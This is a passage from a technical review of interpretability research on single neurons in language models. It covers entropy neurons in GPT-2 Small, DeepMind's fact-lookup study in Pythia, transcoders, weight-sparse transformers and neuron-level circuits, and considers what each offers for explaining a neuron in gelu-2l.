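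This is the best existing example of the second part of the standard, though it covers only part of the input. It leaves out the other six heads, and the current token is always "the". It predicts a contribution to the pre-activation, not the activation itself. Gibson did not study how the neurons affect the rest of the model or test them by ablation. The method is also limited to the first layer, and it suits models that add position embeddings to token embeddings. The model gelu-2l should meet that last condition, as gelu-4l does, so one of its first-layer neurons is a natural next candidate. It is easy to check whether enough of gelu-2l's first-layer heads spread their attention widely. All of Gibson's experiments together took under ten minutes on one modest GPU.

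The token at the neuron's own position needs separate treatment, and Oskin found that the weights only partly predict its effect. In a 12-layer model, Oskin ranked 512 common tokens by how strongly a neuron's input weights favoured them, using token vectors measured at the neuron's own layer. Oskin then compared this ranking with the neuron's activations when each token was put in place. After correction for chance, the weights identified 58.9 per cent of a neuron's eight strongest tokens, but for the top 256 the agreement was worse than chance.

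This happens because GELU dips below zero, which reverses the order of the activations relative to the inputs among tokens that strongly inhibit a neuron. In a model that used a sigmoid instead, the agreement barely declined. A solver can avoid much of this problem by comparing the weights with pre-activations, then applying GELU at the end to get the rule for weak firing.

### A neuron that lowers the model's confidence

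The most complete account of an individual GPT-2 neuron concerns number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified it as one of six "entropy neurons" that make the model's predictions less certain without favouring any particular token. (Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.)

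These neurons enlarge the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits by the same factor. This makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as probable as the second. If a neuron increases the LayerNorm scale by a quarter, the logits become 3.2 and 1.6, and the first token is only about 5 times as probable.

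To do this without side effects, a neuron has to write something that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. About a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no influence on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by ablating each neuron twice, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the scale removed a large part of the entropy neurons' effect but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Direct logit attribution treats the scale as fixed and would miss this effect, so it is worth running the ablation both ways when studying a second-layer neuron in gelu-2l.

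Neuron 2378 is especially active when text repeats. The researchers built prompts by duplicating 100 tokens of web text, and the model became much more confident during the second copy. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss when a confident prediction is right and preventing a large loss when one is wrong.

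To find the source of the neuron's input, the team then disabled the three strongest induction heads, in the sixth and seventh layers, by forcing them to attend to the first token of the text. Induction heads do roughly this when nothing repeats. Disabling one of the three clearly lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling all three brought it close to its level in the first copy.

This neuron has a well-tested output and interventions on both sides, which covers the third and fourth parts of the standard. The evidence for the first two parts is weaker. "Fires on repeated text" describes one situation well, but nobody has shown that it predicts the neuron's activation across ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues also did not derive the neuron's input weights from what the induction heads write. Several layers separate the heads from the neuron, and the team says its evidence for a general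 signal that induction has occurred is preliminary.

### Twenty-seven named neurons in one layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) interprets the entire MLP that contains neuron 2378. Using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, Balogh assigns roles to 27 of its 3,072 neurons and leaves the rest, about 3,040, as entangled. Seven "consensus" neurons fire on most ordinary text. The other twenty form what Balogh calls an exception handler, centred on neuron 2123. That neuron fires strongly on 11.3 per cent of tokens, often where a word fragment leaves the continuation unclear.

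The causal evidence for these roles is weak. Zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1 per cent, so Balogh calls the neuron diagnostic rather than causal. Zeroing all twenty exception neurons raises perplexity by 2.1 per cent. Zeroing only the five "core" neurons among them, which produce more than half of the group's output by size, raises it by 0.2 per cent.

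Balogh treats the core as a single unit because its neurons fire on nearly the same tokens, with an overlap of up to 0.998, where 1 means exactly the same tokens. But these neurons fire on 90 to 100 per cent of the tokens in question. Two unrelated neurons that each fired on 99.9 per cent of tokens would also overlap by 0.998, so the figure means little unless we know how often each neuron fires.

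Four of Balogh's twenty exception neurons (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are also among the six entropy neurons, which raises doubts about the roles Balogh gives them. Balogh describes 2123 and 2910 as pushing the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", and 584 and 2378 as suppressing wrong candidates. Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding ignores nearly all of these neurons' output, so a list of the tokens they favour reflects only the small remainder. Their account also explains how a neuron can have a large output but little direct effect on the logits. It is better supported than Balogh's because their experiment separated effects through LayerNorm from direct effects, and Balogh's ablations did not.

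Balogh's descriptions of when the neurons fire may still be useful starting points, although they come from one model and one kind of text. They summarize activation patterns, and Balogh did not trace the inputs of any of the 27 neurons back through the earlier layers.

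## Whether the single neuron is the right unit to explain

Even a perfect account of one neuron might explain very little about the model. Under superposition, a model could represent "this text is about baseball" through slight activity in fifty neurons, each of which also helps represent many other things. The rule for any one of those neurons would then be a list of unrelated fragments, and anyone who wanted to know how the model handles baseball would still need to understand the other forty-nine. The list could still be right or wrong, so problem 1.5 would still make sense, but its answer would be long and less useful.

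### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In December 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, with Nanda leading the research, published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about trying to explain neurons that seemed likely to work this way. The team gave Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". For these prompts, the team chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model predicted with a probability above 50 per cent.

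The Google DeepMind team first isolated the parts of the model that do the lookup. Heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. The MLPs in layers three to seven then turn the two names into a representation of the athlete, and a head in the 17th layer reads the sport from it. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace everything before the third layer with a sum of two vectors, one for each name, and remove the later attention layers from the lookup. The remaining five MLPs still led to the right sport for 86 per cent of athletes.

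This removed most of the obstacles to tracing a neuron's input, since attention no longer mattered and the input was a known sum. The remaining problem was to explain how the neurons combine the names. They can't just add up evidence from each name, because in a linear model the basketball scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must have the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so some wrong names would score highly too.

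The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect particular full names and output all the facts the model has stored about those athletes. Experiments counted against it. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs made the predictions worse, so later layers use the output of earlier ones. Different facts about the same athlete relied on different neurons. Among nine facts about Michael Jordan, only two depended on moderately similar neurons, and both were years.

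The third experiment measured how much more a neuron fires on a full name than its separate parts would predict:

a(Michael Jordan) − a(Keith Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) + a(Keith Smith)

A neuron that fires at 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the rest scores 1, while a neuron that only adds up the two names scores 0. Among neurons whose output the sport-reading head uses directly, the neuron's own GELU contributed a median of about 23 per cent of this excess over addition. Most of the combining had already happened in earlier neurons.

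A second hypothesis was that the early MLPs scramble each name into a distinct, arbitrary vector, and the later MLPs look up the sport from that vector. Two results count against pure scrambling. A linear classifier for sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, whereas pure scrambling would leave no readable information about sport in the early layers. Known names also produced larger outputs in the early layers than unknown names did, whereas pure scrambling would treat them alike. A weaker version, with partial scrambling, fits the results, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify.

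One neuron, number 6045 in the sixth layer, did stand out. In random pairs of a baseball player and another athlete, it fired more strongly for the baseball player 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that the second case might not be random, because American football has no goals and the neuron also suppresses "football" as an answer. Nobody seems to have tested this. The neuron clearly affects one task, but "fires on baseball players" would not reliably predict when it fires in ordinary text.

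The team concluded that it had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal", after six or seven person-months on the whole project. One likely reason is that memorised facts have little structure to discover. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport, for example, doesn't help you work out George Brett's. The team also trained networks of just one or two MLP layers to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret. This is discouraging for problem 1.5 because it suggests that a small model doesn't guarantee simple neurons. A neuron that helps carry out a general rule, such as induction, is probably a better choice than one that helps store facts.

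Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders. Nanda still thought the project had been a good idea at the start and a useful reason to move away from trying to reverse engineer everything.

### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to imitate one MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. Each hidden unit, or feature, i has an input direction e_i and an output direction d_i. For an MLP input x, its activation is

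z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The transcoder's output is the sum of z_i × d_i over all features, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared difference from the real MLP's output plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most features at zero on any given token.

Ignoring LayerNorm, transcoder feature i contributes z_i × (d_i · e_j) to the input of a later feature j at the same position, where z_i is feature i's activation, d_i is its decoder vector, and e_j is feature j's encoder vector. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed by the weights. Sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP don't allow this split, because every connection between their features runs through thousands of GELUs and changes with the input. Ordinary neurons already have the same split in their pre-activation sums, so the advantage of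 a transcoder over neurons is that fewer units are active and their meanings may be easier to read.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by interpreting features without reading any text that activated them. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's ninth layer, they traced a strong activation back to earlier features and looked up which vocabulary tokens activated those. The trace pointed to a semicolon at the current position, a year before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature fired on semicolons inside academic citations, and the top examples confirmed it. A solver could use the same procedure on a neuron in gelu-2l to guard against seeing only the evidence that fits a favoured label.

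They also returned to the circuit that compares years in GPT-2 Small. When they kept only a few units of the 11th MLP, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, and even the whole transcoder did not fully match the original layer. Their tracing method also treats attention patterns as fixed, and someone would still have to show that the real MLP works the way the transcoder does.

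Later work suggests that some transcoder features closely copy real neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for much larger models and looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. These near-copies produced over half of all feature activations in late layers but were much rarer in early layers. They were also the features that reappeared when training started from a different random seed, and they best matched how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input.

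In the layer Shabalin and Piotrowski checked, a transcoder feature that copied a neuron typically fired about a third as often as the neuron. The neurons' strongest activations were about as coherent as those of transcoder features, but their activations across a broader range were less coherent. A transcoder may therefore look cleaner partly because it drops much of a neuron's weaker firing, and a solution to problem 1.5 has to explain that weaker firing.

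The same study found little evidence of neurons dedicated to a single phrase such as "ice cream". For 76 per cent of the 1,500 two-word phrases tested, the best-matching transcoder feature had the phrase in its top example, but for the best-matching neuron the figure was close to zero. The models in the study use gated neurons, so the result may not carry over to gelu-2l, but it is sensible to expect its neurons to follow rules broader than a single phrase.

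### Training neurons to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers while setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a neuron could read from and write to just a few coordinates of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one feature over many neurons, because each extra neuron uses up scarce connections.

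One of the traced circuits closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. It begins with two neurons in the first MLP. Neuron 985 fires on any opening quotation mark, single or double. Neuron 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses neuron 985's signal as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark. The head uses neuron 460's signal as its value, so it copies a positive or negative number that selects the matching mark.

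The whole circuit has nine connections. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections in total to the rest of the model, few enough for one person to inspect. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits and found that performance on the task survived when they fixed everything else at its average activation, but dropped severely when they deleted only the circuit. They also checked their descriptions of the nodes by patching. On the full range of training text, only some nodes kept exactly the same meaning.

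A second circuit counts nested brackets. It stores nesting depth as an average over the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing known answers, so a solver could look for a similar prediction about a neuron in gelu-2l.

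Sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same prediction error. But at a fixed size, making the weights sparser made the model worse, and matching an ordinary model's ability took 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Understanding a neuron in a sparse model also doesn't explain one in gelu-2l. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one and learned maps between their activations. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapping the change to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to predict the other quotation mark. This links one signal in the two models but doesn't identify which of the ordinary model's neurons carry it.

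The circuits themselves are also open to doubt. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10. Some nodes also changed roles. One distinguished women's names in the pruned model but responded to men's names in the intact one. The replication set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their average activations, which may have worsened these problems. Still, removing most of a model can change what the remaining neurons do, so a solver should check a neuron's role with the rest of the model running normally.

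Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights on text like each model's training data. A language model wrote a short Python function to predict the positions where each weight matters. The function passed if keeping the weight only at those positions recovered at least 75 per cent of its effect, and keeping it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. On fresh text, 15 and 10 per cent of nonzero weights in two sparse models had functions that reliably passed, against 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Even in models built to be readable, most nonzero weights had no short rule that this method could find. The test would work equally well for a neuron, and it penalises rules that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow.

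### Returning to ordinary neurons

Ordinary neurons may be more usable than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored the model by the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one, and judged sets of neurons by two measures.

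Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when every neuron outside the set is fixed at its average activation. Completeness measures how much remains when only the neurons in the set are fixed at their averages. Both use a scale on which 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose the right verb's logit is 4 higher than the wrong verb's in the full model, and the two are equal when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the difference is 3.8 when only the neurons outside the set are fixed and 0.2 when only those in the set are fixed, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

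About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, roughly matching the best results from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller and was one of two changes that made this result possible. Earlier comparisons had used coordinates of the MLP's output, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together.

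The other change was to choose the neurons with RelP. This method runs the model on a prompt, freezes the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the gating part of each nonlinearity at their values on that prompt, and computes the gradient of the score in the resulting linear model. A neuron's importance is this gradient times its activation, or times the difference in activation between two contrasting prompts. The pre-activation sum for gelu-2l uses similar freezing, and neither method explains why a head attends where it does. But RelP only selects the neurons, and the two measures come from ablations in the original model.

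The result shows that a small set of neurons can support one behaviour, but not what any of them does. The test sentences came from four templates, so a neuron could pass the test and still fire on many unrelated inputs elsewhere. The count also treats the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. The ablations replace only neurons, so the attention heads still contribute to the behaviour, and their role is left unexplained.

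A second experiment by Arora and colleagues focuses more on individual neurons. To trace how the model gets from "the state containing Dallas" to "Austin", they found 257 important neurons automatically, then picked 23 by hand because their descriptions seemed meaningful. One of them, neuron 8079 in the 24th layer, appears to help the model name a capital. Changing its strength switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence of how the neuron affects the model's answers on this task, but the other 234 neurons in the circuit remain unexplained.

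Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measured how often small groups of neurons suffice in Llama 3.1 8B on varied text. They grouped neurons that often mattered together, and counted a prompt as covered if one group of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. Only 10.3 per cent of new prompts were covered. Some of the other prompts may depend on groups that the search missed, but the verb result isn't representative of language modelling in general.

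One group contains six neurons that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed most predictions substantially. When a neuron's rule looks good but ablating the neuron alone does nothing, it is worth ablating it together with neurons that have similar output weights.

### Splitting one neuron into parts

If a neuron does have many unrelated functions, a solver could try to list them. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed a way to do this from the weights alone. Their method scores tokens using the unembedding, and searches for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that have scores concentrated on a few tokens. After finding one such direction, it sets those tokens aside and searches again, 50 times in all.

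A language model then described each direction and wrote texts to match. For 46 to 71 per cent of the descriptions, depending on the layer, these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline. In a second test, a language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and chose among five descriptions, one of them for the direction that best matched the text. It chose correctly 49 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The paper calls these results faithfulness and completeness too, but they measure something different from Arora's ablations, and here a higher completeness is better.

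Avrahamy and colleagues also deleted single directions from a neuron's input weights. The neuron then nearly stopped responding to texts matched to the deleted direction and responded almost normally to the others. The drop is partly expected, because they matched each text to the direction it aligned with most. The nearly normal response to the other texts is more informative, since it suggests that the fragments are separate.

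Descriptions built from these fragments beat a strong baseline built from top examples most clearly on moderately strong activations, winning 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. The method is therefore a promising source of clauses for a neuron's rule in gelu-2l, although the original tests used only much larger models. It would probably fail on a second-layer neuron that responds to repetition itself.
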